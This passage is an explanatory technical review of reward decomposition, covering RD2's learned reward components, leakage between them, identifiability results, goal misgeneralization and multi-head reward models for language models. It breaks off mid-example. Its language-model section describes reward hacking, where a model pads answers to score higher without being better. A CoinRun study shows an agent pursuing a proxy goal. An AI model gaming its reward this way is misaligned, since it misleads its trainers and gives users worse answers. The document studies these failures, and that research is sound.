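$$L_{\text{div2}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \log \min_{g_{ij}} \big(g_i(\hat{s}_i,a) - g_{ij}(\hat{s}_j,a)\big)^2$$

The loss is high when the extra network predicts well, so training changes the masks to make its predictions worse. Using prediction error this way assumes that the entropy of a reward depends only on its variance. This is true for a bell-shaped distribution, but many game rewards are 0 on most steps and a fixed number on a few. Doubling such a reward quadruples its variance without making it harder to predict when the reward will come. After reading the researchers' reply, one reviewer still had doubts about the derivation of both diversity losses.

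Like the definitions, the losses don't determine how to divide a function of shared features between the predictors. If a function of the agent's position moves from one predictor to the other, the sum and the masks stay the same. The extra networks also receive the agent's position, so they can predict the change. None of the losses has to change, so training doesn't favor either version.

### Telling "both" from "neither"

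Lin and colleagues tested the reward split on Monster-Treasure, where they knew the true components. Finding the treasure was worth 2 points and colliding with the monster −2. The network received the action and six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. It trained on only the total reward, with the first version of the diversity loss and a mask that didn't depend on the state.

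The masks selected the right features, which were the agent's and the treasure's coordinates for one component and the agent's and the monster's for the other. The agent's coordinates had significantly larger mask values in one component than in the other, which the researchers attribute to the diversity loss. They count a feature as part of a component if its mask value doesn't go to zero.

The paper gives predictions for four situations:

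| Situation | True treasure reward | Predicted | True monster reward | Predicted | True total | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.13 | 2 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0 | −0.14 | −2 | −1.86 | −2 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2 | 1.92 | −2 | −1.84 | 0 | 0.08 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the reward alone doesn't show whether a step was uneventful or the agent found the treasure and hit the monster. RD2 can tell these cases apart because it learns the two events from other steps. When the agent finds the treasure with no monster nearby, the treasure predictor learns that these positions are worth 2 points. The monster predictor learns about collisions in the same way. When both events happen together, each predictor responds to its own features. Grimm and Singh's method can't separate the two events on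 such a step, because every share of a total of 0 is 0. But RD2 needs the events to happen separately some of the time. If the monster always sat on the treasure, the total would be 0 on every step and there would be nothing to learn.

The predictions are less accurate for the components than for the total. Each component is wrong by 0.08 to 0.16 points, but the two errors have opposite signs, so the totals are wrong by at most 0.08. The sum loss can't correct errors that cancel out. These errors could arise because both components take the agent's position as input, which allows reward to move between them, or because training was unfinished. Four examples aren't enough to tell which.

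The Monster-Treasure result is good evidence that the principle can work under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied features that were already separate, the reward had exactly two sources, and the mask was fixed. In Atari, the network had to learn its own features, the masks changed with the state, and the researchers used the second diversity loss because they found it worked better. The test therefore doesn't validate the exact version of RD2 used in Atari. It also checked only the predicted rewards, not the values an agent would use to choose its actions.

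### Training an agent at the same time

To play Atari, an RD2 agent learns the components and its Q-values together. Training repeats the following updates, using stored experience:

1. Every 4 steps, the reward predictors learn from the sum loss and the compactness loss, and the extra networks learn to predict each component from the other's features.
2. Every 16 steps, the masks change to increase the extra networks' errors.
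3. Every 4 steps, the Q-value heads learn from the total reward. This is the main update.
4. Every 4 steps, each Q-value head also learns from the predicted reward for its own component. This is the per-component update.

Lin and colleagues used two components in every game and compared RD2 with Rainbow and with their own distributional method from 2019, averaging each learning curve over three training runs. RD2 scored lower than both at first, which the researchers attribute to noise in the predicted components. Once the reward predictors had partly learned to split the reward, RD2 improved faster and overtook both methods. Lin and colleagues conclude that RD2 needs much less experience to reach a given score.

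One reviewer was sceptical about the size of RD2's lead over Rainbow. The reviewer listed the games as Gopher, UpNDown, Asterix and Centipede, called this an unusual selection, and warned that settings tuned on a few Atari games may not suit the rest. The researchers resolved the concern about the choice of games in their reply, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. Another reviewer found it unclear how sensitive RD2 is to its settings. This matters because RD2 has several more settings than Rainbow, and Lin and colleagues tried six values for each of three learning rates.

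A third reviewer asked whether the extra components would stay empty if there were more components than sources of reward. Under RD2's definition they can't, because an empty set of features is a subset of every other set. The diversity loss would push an extra component to take over part of the reward, even if the reward had only one real source. Someone therefore has to choose a suitable number of components in advance, and the experiments with two components don't show how.

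The researchers also removed each loss in turn:

| Removed loss | Effect |
|---|---|
| Sum | Scores fell dramatically, because the components were essentially random |
| Diversity | The split became trivial and no longer sped up learning |
| Compactness | The agent did worse, mainly later in training |

The best evidence that the split itself matters comes from removing the diversity loss. The agent kept the same Q-value heads and reward predictors, but it lost its advantage when the split became trivial. However, the researchers didn't remove the per-component update. They could have tested an agent that learned the components but trained its Q-value heads only on the total, which would show how much of the gain comes from using the components to train those heads.

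### What do the heads learn?

It would be natural to assume that each of RD2's Q-value heads predicts the future reward from its own component. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RD2, describe it as learning a separate value function for each source of reward, and they give only the per-component update. But the main update minimises a different error:

$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_i Q_i(s',a') - \sum_i Q_i(s,a)\Big)^2$$

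This formula uses only the sum of the heads, so mistakes that cancel out between heads don't change the error. The same is true of the distributional method.

Researchers who train teams of agents know this problem well. In value decomposition networks, or VDN, each agent has its own Q-function, and training compares only their sum with the team's reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, point out that an individual agent's function therefore doesn't estimate an expected return. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes that each "can be any arbitrary value in the sum". VDN does limit each function to a single agent's observations and actions. In RD2, the masks apply to the reward predictors, but the algorithm defines every Q-value head on the full state and the same action, so the main update does nothing to make the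 heads specialise.

The main update can make the total correct while leaving the components wrong. On the delivery robot's short route, the true component values are 10 for delivery and −4 for risk, a total of 6. Suppose each head is a table and both start at 0. The main update changes both by the same amount, so they rise together until each reaches 3. Their sum is then correct and the main update stops, although the delivery head is 7 points too low and the risk head is 7 points too high.

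The per-component update could correct this, but Lin and colleagues set its learning rate to one ten-thousandth of the main one. If an update at the main rate closed 10% of the gap between a head and its target, a per-component update would close 0.001%. The main update would need about 7 steps to halve an error in the total, and the per-component update would need about 69,000 to halve an error in a single head. A larger error wouldn't make up for the low rate, because the researchers used Adam, which bases the size of each change mainly on the learning rate.

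Small changes can add up over a long training run. The agents that Lin and colleagues trained in 2019 played for 25 million steps, which would mean about 6 million updates if they updated once every 4 steps. In the table example, the main update wouldn't oppose the correction, so the heads would eventually reach the right values. A neural network is less predictable because it spreads its updates over a vast number of states, and every main update can also disturb the difference between the heads. The targets also change because the reward predictors keep learning.

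The ablation suggests that the components influence the agent, because removing the sum loss would hardly matter if the per-component update had no effect. But it doesn't show that the heads are accurate. Without the sum loss, the predicted components no longer add up to the true reward, so even a weak update keeps pushing the total in the wrong direction. Even with the sum loss, the individual heads can be wrong while the total is right, as in the robot example.

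The researchers chose the learning rate from six values ranging from the main rate to 1/100,000 of it, presumably picking the one that gave the best scores. A higher rate might have produced more accurate component values but a lower score, so the best setting for the agent's play may not be the best for someone trying to interpret its heads.

RD2's higher scores therefore don't establish that its heads estimate component values accurately. One could test this directly by running the trained agent, adding up the discounted rewards that the predictors assign to each component, and comparing these sums with the heads' outputs. MacGlashan and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find errors in an agent that landed well, but Lin and colleagues don't report one for RD2.

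## Do learned components stay separate, and do they hold on new tasks?

RD2's heads can be wrong even when its predicted components are right, and the predicted components have errors of their own. One is leakage, where reward from one source ends up in another source's component, so changing that component's weight affects both sources. Lin and colleagues don't measure RD2's leakage in Atari games, but they print its predicted components for eight frames.

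### Leakage in eight frames

Four of the frames come from UpNDown, where the agent drives a car and earns 2 points for jumping on another car and 3 for hitting a flag. The other four come from Gopher, where the agent earns 0.15 points for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. The table's last column gives the smaller component as a share of the sum of the two.

| Game | Event | True reward | Component 1 | Component 2 | Smaller share |
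|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpNDown | Jumping on a car | 2 | 1.68 | 0.34 | 17% |
| UpNDown | Jumping on a car | 2 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| UpNDown | Hitting a flag | 3 | 0.13 | 2.85 | 4% |
| UpNDown | Hitting a flag | 3 | 0.35 | 2.78 | 11% |
| Gopher | Filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Gopher | Filling a hole | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 21% |
| Gopher | Catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 26% |
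| Gopher | Catching a gopher | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 29% |

In all eight frames, the larger component is the right one for the event, so RD2 found the two sources. But the smaller component's share ranges from about 1.5% to 29%, and it varies widely even between two frames of the same event. Lin and colleagues chose the frames as illustrations, so we can't estimate an average rate from them. The frames also show only steps with a reward. On the far more common steps without one, the two components might still be nonzero and cancel out.

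In these two Gopher frames, changing the weights would have unintended effects. If an operator wants the agent to pursue only gophers and switches off the hole-filling component, that also removes about a quarter of the reward for catching a gopher. If the operator switches off the gopher component instead, the agent still gets 0.21 or 0.24 points for a gopher, about twice what it gets for a hole.

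Both learned components are larger when the agent catches a gopher than when it fills a hole, so no positive weights could make a filled hole worth more than a caught gopher in these frames. With the true components, any weight above 5.3 on hole-filling would make the filled hole worth more.

The two events in each game give rewards of different sizes, so anyone who knew those sizes could have separated these frames perfectly with the much simpler method of sorting rewards by size. Giving the whole reward to whichever component is larger would also work here. But sorting by size fails when two sources give the same reward, and giving everything to the larger component fails when two events happen on the same step, a case RD2 handled well in Monster-Treasure.

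Lin and colleagues also present a saliency map for each component. In Gopher, one map highlights the ground and the other highlights the gopher. The components look more separate in the maps than in the numbers because the maps show which parts of the screen affect a prediction, not how much of the reward it contains.

In UpNDown, component 1 represents jumping on cars in the reward frames but flags in the description of the maps. The frames and maps may come from different training runs, since nothing in RD2's training determines which reward source gets which number. An operator who retrained the agent would have to check which source each component represented before reusing any weights.

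### A transfer that leaves the total unchanged

More training wouldn't necessarily remove leakage, because RD2's criterion doesn't determine a unique split. In Monster-Treasure, for instance, any function $h$ of the agent's position $x$ can move from one component to the other:

$$R_1' = R_1 + h(x), \qquad R_2' = R_2 - h(x).$$

The sum stays the same, and so do the minimal sub-states, unless $h$ happens to cancel a component's dependence on the position.

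A transfer that is small on each step can be large in the long run. For any fixed policy, the component values become

$$Q_1' = Q_1 + H, \qquad Q_2' = Q_2 - H, \qquad H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h(x_t)\Big].$$

If $h$ is 0.1 everywhere, the discount factor is 0.99 and the task never ends, then $H$ is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. One component value rises by 10 and the other falls by 10. If the true values were 1 for treasure and −1 for the monster, a person would see 11 and −11 and might conclude that the agent expects to hit the monster repeatedly. The total would be 0 in both cases, and the agent would behave the same way.

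The behaviour can change once someone changes the weights. The new total is

$$w_1 Q_1' + w_2 Q_2' = w_1 Q_1 + w_2 Q_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,H.$$

The last term disappears when the weights are equal. With weights of 2 and 1, it adds 0.1 points on every step. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every action by the same 10 points, so the agent's choices don't change. But if the task can end, the agent collects the extra points only while the episode lasts, which rewards it for prolonging the episode.

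Suppose the delivery robot's components contain this transfer, with the extra 0.1 per step in the delivery component, and that its last delivery of the day ends the episode. If an operator doubles the weight on delivery, the robot can earn 10 points by driving around forever. That is more than it would get for a last delivery originally worth less than about 5 points, even with the delivery's value doubled. If the operator instead doubles the weight on risk to make the robot more careful, the extra term becomes a penalty of 0.1 per step, which encourages the robot to hurry.

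This is a derivation, and nobody has reported an RD2 agent that behaves this way. Lin and colleagues always gave the components equal weights, so their experiments couldn't have revealed the problem. A transfer of 0.1 is realistic, because on the uneventful step in their Monster-Treasure examples, the predicted components were 0.11 and −0.15 when both should have been 0. In the other three examples, the treasure component was too low instead of too high, so the transfer wasn't constant across the examples.

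Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved a similar result for teams of agents. For methods like VDN, they worked out the exact solution of one round of training and found that each agent's value function contains a leftover term $w_i(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. These terms can be anything at all, as long as they add up to zero:

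$$\sum_i w_i(x_i) = 0.$$

In their setting, every agent's observation reveals the underlying state, so the agents share information, just as RD2's components share the agent's position. The leftover terms don't affect which action an agent chooses, because none of them depends on that agent's own action. But they would mislead anyone who compared the agents' values to see which agent contributed most.

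A convention can make the split unique. Lengerich and colleagues use one to separate the terms in additive models, but their method averages over the data, so the result depends on which data it uses. A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour affects the data it collects, so its components can change when its behaviour does.

For example, suppose the treasure is worth 2 points and is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells. An agent that wanders at random is at the treasure one time in 16, so the treasure reward averages 0.125 points. Moving this average into a separate term leaves a treasure component of 1.875 at the treasure and −0.125 elsewhere. If a trained agent is at the treasure a quarter of the time, the average rises to 0.5 and the component becomes 1.5 at the treasure and −0.5 elsewhere, although the rules of the game are the same.

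### Sources that always occur together

The training data can also leave the split undetermined. Suppose the delivery robot earns 7 points for a delivery and 3 for plugging into a charger, and every customer so far has had a charger at the door, which the robot always used. Let $D$ be 1 when the robot delivers and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the same for charging. A split that pays $a$ for deliveries and $b$ for charging predicts

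$$R = aD + bC = (a+b)\,D \quad \text{whenever } C = D.$$

Any two numbers that add up to 10 fit the data, so no method that receives only the total can determine whether the true split is 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 10 and 0, however much data of this kind it has. An algorithm will still produce a split, but that split will reflect the algorithm's built-in biases, such as RD2's bias toward small masks. When a new customer has no charger, the robot will earn 7 points, while the three splits predict 7, 5 and 10.

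The agent's behavior can also cause the coincidence. If customers' chargers were optional but the robot had learned to use them every time, its data would look the same. RD2's criterion doesn't refer to any policy, but its data come from an agent that follows one, so what RD2 can separate depends partly on how that agent behaves.

Agents that learn from a single total reward can fail in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin always meant reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

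More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed at random in the last 20% of the level. Training therefore has to include some cases where the reward sources occur separately, but it doesn't have to cover every way they could.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of level. In some, pursuing a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level, leads to different behavior from pursuing the true goal. In the others it doesn't, so an agent that had learned the proxy would still appear to do well. The researchers also scored their agents on the proxy, which they never used in training. In the first kind of level, agents that did badly on the true goal often did well on the proxy, which means they were competently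 pursuing the wrong goal.

Properties that are only partly correlated can also be hard to separate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) studies models that try to learn disentangled descriptions of images, with a separate number for each property that varies. Its opening example is that tall people tend to have long feet. A model trained only on people who fit this pattern may learn one number for overall size instead of separate numbers for height and foot length.

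Researchers trained 4,260 models, some of them on images in which two properties, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, were correlated. Those models mixed the correlated properties. When the correlation was strong, even the model that scored best out of 180 on one measure of disentanglement used two numbers that each blended size with angle. The researchers also proved that a model that assumes independent properties can fit correlated data perfectly only by mixing them in this way. Training such a model to fit the data better would therefore push it away from the separation people want.

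The models could still handle some combinations of properties that were missing from the training data, so mixed factors don't always prevent a model from working on new cases. A small number of labelled images was enough to separate the properties after training. Pairs of images that differed in only some properties also helped. The closest equivalent for rewards would be for a person to label a few steps with the event that earned the points. This would take little work in Gopher, but the components would no longer be learned from the total alone.

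### When can hidden parts be recovered?

A hidden factor is identifiable if enough data would determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that identifying independent factors from data requires further assumptions about the model and the data.

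Two independent, bell-shaped quantities $x$ and $y$ with the same spread show why. Replace them with

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new quantities are also independent, and their distributions are bell-shaped with the same spread. A program given only images generated from these factors can't determine whether $x$ and $y$ or $u$ and $v$ are the original factors, even though $u$ and $v$ each mix $x$ and $y$. Locatello and colleagues showed that such replacements also exist for independent factors with other distributions.

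They then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that disentangled models needed less data for later tasks.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to RD2, which learns from rewards as well as images, but choosing a model is difficult for RD2 too. Without the true components, a researcher can't easily tell which of several runs has the least leakage, and one reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper found it unclear how sensitive the method is to its initial conditions. Grimm and Singh could rank their runs by a score, but it measures whether an agent can collect the components separately, not whether the components match the real sources.

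Some assumptions do make the parts identifiable. If the features are known and the components have none in common, the split is unique up to a constant. Suppose two splits agree for every combination of $x$ and $y$, where $x$ stands for one component's features and $y$ for the other's:

$$R_1(x) + R_2(y) = R_1'(x) + R_2'(y).$$

Rearranging gives

$$R_1(x) - R_1'(x) = R_2'(y) - R_2(y).$$

The left side depends only on $x$ and the right side only on $y$, so both must be constant. A designer could also remove the constant by requiring both components to be zero on a step where nothing happens. The argument fails for Monster-Treasure because both components need the agent's position.

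In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) studied the harder case where the program must also discover the features. Their program draws an image as a sum of simpler images, one for each object. They proved that it recovers each object's hidden features as a separate block if the objects share no features, the training data form one connected region, and each object's image changes with its features in a complicated enough way.

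This last condition requires many output numbers. For $d$ hidden features divided into blocks of sizes $|B|$, the minimum is

$$d + \sum_B \frac{|B|\,(|B|+1)}{2}.$$

Two balls, each with a horizontal and a vertical position, give four features in two blocks of two, so the theorem requires at least 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 numbers. The researchers' 64-by-64-pixel colour images contain 12,288, which is more than enough. A reward is only one number, so the theorem can't guarantee that a program will find the features behind it.

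Even when all the conditions hold, constants that sum to zero can be added to the parts without changing their total. In an image, this only shifts some fixed colour from one object's picture to another's, but in a reward it can move, for example, 0.1 points per step from one component to another, which adds up over time.

The theorem also gives a reason to expect additive parts to work in new situations. Lachapelle and colleagues trained programs on images of two balls that were never both in the upper half. The additive program could reconstruct images with both balls high, but an ordinary one couldn't. On these images, the additive program scored 89.5 out of 100 for recovering the balls' true heights, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary one. By analogy, an agent that had learned each reward component correctly could predict the reward for meeting the treasure and the monster at once, even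 if it had only met them separately.

Newer theory relaxes some of the conditions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) proved in *Mechanistic Independence* that a program can identify groups of factors that are statistically dependent, as long as they affect the data in sufficiently separate ways. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the factors shared by overlapping sets stay separate from the exclusive ones. A result like this could help a program work out that the monster and treasure components share the agent's position, but it wouldn't determine how to divide a reward that depends on that position.

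Two papers prove identifiability for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Both try to separate what should affect the score from what shouldn't, rather than split a reward into several objectives. The proof in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that the learned factor stay independent of the environment the data come from. The proof in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) builds on one for multitask learning, where a program learns several related tasks together.

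Having several tasks can also help separate reward components. Suppose the robot's operator knows that deliveries earn double the reward in a second, otherwise identical town. Subtracting the first town's reward from the second's, for the same state and action, leaves exactly the delivery component.

### Reusing policies when the reward changes

Grimm and Singh ran the most direct test of whether a learned split is useful after the task changes. They changed Assault, Pac-Man and Seaquest so that rewards could be earned only in a certain part of the screen. They again trained an agent to choose between the policies learned for each game's components, and compared this agent with an ordinary DQN.

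In Seaquest and Assault, the agent with the learned policies improved faster than the ordinary DQN and reached a competitive final score, which it didn't do with the original rewards. It also generally did better with more components. Grimm and Singh don't report the same advantage for Pac-Man. With the original rewards in that game, an agent with three policies did slightly better than the ordinary DQN, but adding more policies didn't consistently help.

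This is a test of reusing policies, since the agent didn't need to predict the components' rewards in the changed games. The policies also had a head start because they had already learned to find rewards in the same game, while the ordinary DQN had to learn to play from rewards that were now rarer. A fairer comparison would have included policies trained equally long on the undivided reward, or on an arbitrary split of it.

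The change in reward also suited the method, because the components mostly corresponded to different parts of the screen and the new reward was restricted to one part. An agent could do well by choosing the policies that already went there. The result doesn't show how the agent would do if, for example, sharks stopped earning reward and only divers did. Each curve also comes from only the best-scoring of four splits.

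RD2 should be better suited to new tasks, because it can predict each component's reward for any state and action. But in their RD2 experiments, Lin and colleagues always trained the agent and the components together, in the same game. They didn't train a new agent on components that had already been learned, or change a game's rewards.

RD2's reward predictors learn from states that the original agent visited, so their predictions may be wrong if a new agent with different weights goes elsewhere. For example, if the original agent avoided the monster well, the predictors would have seen few collisions. A new agent that gave the monster less weight would depend on their predictions about collisions. RD2's faster learning in the original games doesn't show whether those predictions would be right, just as HRA's memorised run in Ms. Pac-Man didn't show how it would play an unfamiliar game.

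### Little follow-up work

There appears to be no published replication of RD2, and no later study that measures its leakage or trains a new agent on its components. So the evidence that RD2 separates real sources of reward in complex games still comes from the original paper, mainly from the eight frames and the saliency maps. The evidence for the 2019 method is similarly limited, because Lin and colleagues illustrate its components with only one game, Seaquest.

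Most recent work on reward components starts from a given decomposition. *SLAC* (2025), for example, trains real robots with rewards that people have written as a sum of terms. The robot first practises in a simulator, where it learns abstract actions that each control one thing, such as the position of its base. A table of zeros and ones records which abstract actions matter for each reward term, and the head for that term receives only those actions. This keeps a head from learning accidental connections, such as one between arm movements and a reward for driving to the right place.

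*SLAC* and RD2 both use masks to limit what each part can depend on. But each of *SLAC*'s heads learns from its own reward, so opposite errors in two heads can't cancel out unnoticed, as they can in RD2.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides a language-model agent's reward among a fixed list of subtasks, so it also avoids inferring the components from the total alone. *LOD* learns its components, but from the rewards of many agents.

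Kim and colleagues' TalkToAgent uses a language model to split the reward code and give each component a short name, so users don't have to work out what each one represents, as they do with RD2. This works only if the code is available and contains separate terms. A game that returns only a score, or a person who gives one overall rating, provides no such code.

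## Does splitting the reward work for language models?

A game returns a score after every move, but no such score exists for a helpful answer, so developers train a second model to supply one. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number, learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most common choice, the difference between the scores sets the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$:

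$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%, and so do 103 and 102.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model can learn to write responses that score well but that people don't want. This is called reward hacking, and padding is a common form of it. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and the language model then writes longer answers that are no better.

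In Gopher, whether the agent caught a gopher is a fact about the game, but a language model's reward components, such as helpfulness and correctness, are learned predictions of human judgments and have their own errors. The components also correlate, since a longer answer often contains more useful information. A response usually gets its scores once it is finished, so the methods below split only the reward and don't learn a long-run value for each component, which mostly removes one earlier difficulty. In this section, a head predicts a component's score.

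### Three earlier designs

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) split the reward by collecting separate labels for different kinds of error. A language model answered questions using passages of text, and annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They couldn't mark the same words as both irrelevant and false. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of label and added the three scores with fixed weights.

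The narrower judgments were easier to learn. The completeness model identified the more complete of two answers 71% of the time, while a model trained on overall preferences predicted people's choices 57% of the time. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. In a human evaluation, the language model trained on three rewards made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. Raters preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases, preferred the other model's in 24.5%, and judged the rest to be ties. Splitting the reward may not explain all of the improvement, because two of the three rewards also scored each phrase or sentence separately, while the overall reward scored only the whole answer.

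Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separated quality from length, which a program can measure exactly. Their reward model has a quality head $r^Q$ and a length head $r^L$, and the sum of the two has to predict people's choices. An extra loss uses the correlation $\rho$ between each head's score and the response's length $L$:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

One loss is lowest when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output doesn't correlate with length at all. Another loss makes the two heads use perpendicular directions in the network's features. The researchers then discard the length head and train the language model on the quality head alone.

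On test data, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Among language models that wrote answers of similar length, GPT-4 and human raters preferred those trained with the quality head to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

The quality head still favoured the longer of two responses more often than people did. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures for different kinds of pairs imply that the ordinary reward model chose it about 78% of the time and the quality head about 73%. The extra loss may not have removed this bias because it measures correlation across responses to many prompts rather than comparing two responses to the same prompt.

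In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 components, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each component has its own output, trained on ratings of that quality. A gating network sets the components' weights based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a maths problem.

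Most of the components were highly correlated with verbosity. The gating network's weights can't be negative, so they can't cancel a bias that the components share. The researchers therefore subtract part of the verbosity score from each component:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected component has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. These results don't show how a language model trained on ArmoRM's scores would behave.

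The gating network changes the weights with every prompt, which also makes them harder for a person to inspect or set. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for analysing reward models, warns that any single direction would misrepresent how ArmoRM combines its components.

### Components from comparisons alone

Collecting ratings of 19 qualities is expensive. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for components in ordinary comparisons, where people say only which response is better.

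A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of features, $\phi(x,y)$, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's features from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis to 550,000 of these differences. This technique finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w_i$ becomes a head with the score $w_i^\top \phi(x,y)$. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters yields 4,096 heads.

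The directions in which responses differ most may not be the ones people care about. Luo and colleagues derive a link between the two, but it is approximate and assumes small score differences. The analysis also doesn't determine the sign of each direction, so a head might reward humour or penalise it.

Some heads matched recognisable qualities. In tests with a small Gemma model, the best of the first 100 heads identified the more humorous response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. Choosing the best head on the test data inflates its score, but not enough to explain this result. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 examples, the best would typically get about 64% right.

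Perpendicular directions needn't correspond to separate aims, though. Head 9 was best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, and head 12 was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. An operator who raised the weight on head 9 to get friendlier answers might also get more humorous ones.

The method adapts to a new user by giving more weight to heads that predict a few of that user's choices well. Luo and colleagues tested this with five examples for each of five qualities, and compared their heads with randomly chosen directions weighted the same way.

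| Heads | Gemma, accuracy | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Random, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With Gemma, the better set of random heads achieved about 70% of the improvement over a single head, so much of the benefit came from having many heads and fitting their weights to the user, whatever the heads represented. Principal components still did best with both models. The researchers didn't examine what each head represented, and they measured how well the scores predicted choices, not how a language model behaved after training on those scores.

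### Scores that ignore the question

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, split a reward model's score by what each part depends on, as RD2 does. One part depends only on the response, and the other on both the prompt and the response. They did this because they found that a strong reward model's scores often depended little on the prompt. When they replaced the prompts in its training data with unrelated ones, the differences between the scores of paired responses stayed centred on their original values.

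Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between two responses' scores for prompt $x$. The method divides it into a prompt-free part $\Delta_2$, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part $\Delta(x) - \Delta_2$. It chooses $\Delta_2$ so that the prompt-related part favours neither response on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - \Delta_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is taken over the prompts that could have produced the two responses, weighted by how likely each prompt is. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, and response A scores 3 points more than response B for the first and 1 point more for the second. The prompt-free part of the difference is then 2 points. The prompt-related parts are +1 and −1, which give A a 73% and a 27% probability of being preferred, an average of 50%. A originally scored higher for both prompts, but on the prompt-related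 part alone, B scores higher for the second.

The researchers derived this rule by requiring the prompt-related preferences to contain no information about the prompt-free ones. That requirement alone would allow a useless split, in which an infinite constant in one part cancels an infinite constant in the other, so they also made the prompt-related preferences as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. A simple search then finds $\Delta_2$ without training another model.

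Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. If the prompt-free part is already much higher for the chosen response, more training on that pair could strengthen a bias, so their method trains on other pairs first. They don't use the prompt-related part as a reward, because the true score may not be a sum of two such parts.

They tested the method on a dataset in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. An ordinary reward model quickly learned to favour length and averaged 50.6 on RewardBench. With the new selection rule, it averaged 55.8. In another test, they added copies of examples with the preferences reversed and an instruction to make the answer as short or as long as possible. A model that ignored the prompt would see the same pair of responses with opposite preferences. The ordinary model averaged 46.4 and the new method averaged 51.6, close to the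 52.0 of a model trained without the added copies.

### When one component dominates the sum

Even well-separated components can have very unequal effects on training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the language model writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

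Developers usually add multiple rewards together before this step. Suppose a model writes four translations, and one scorer rates accuracy from 0 to 1 while another rates readability from 0 to 10.

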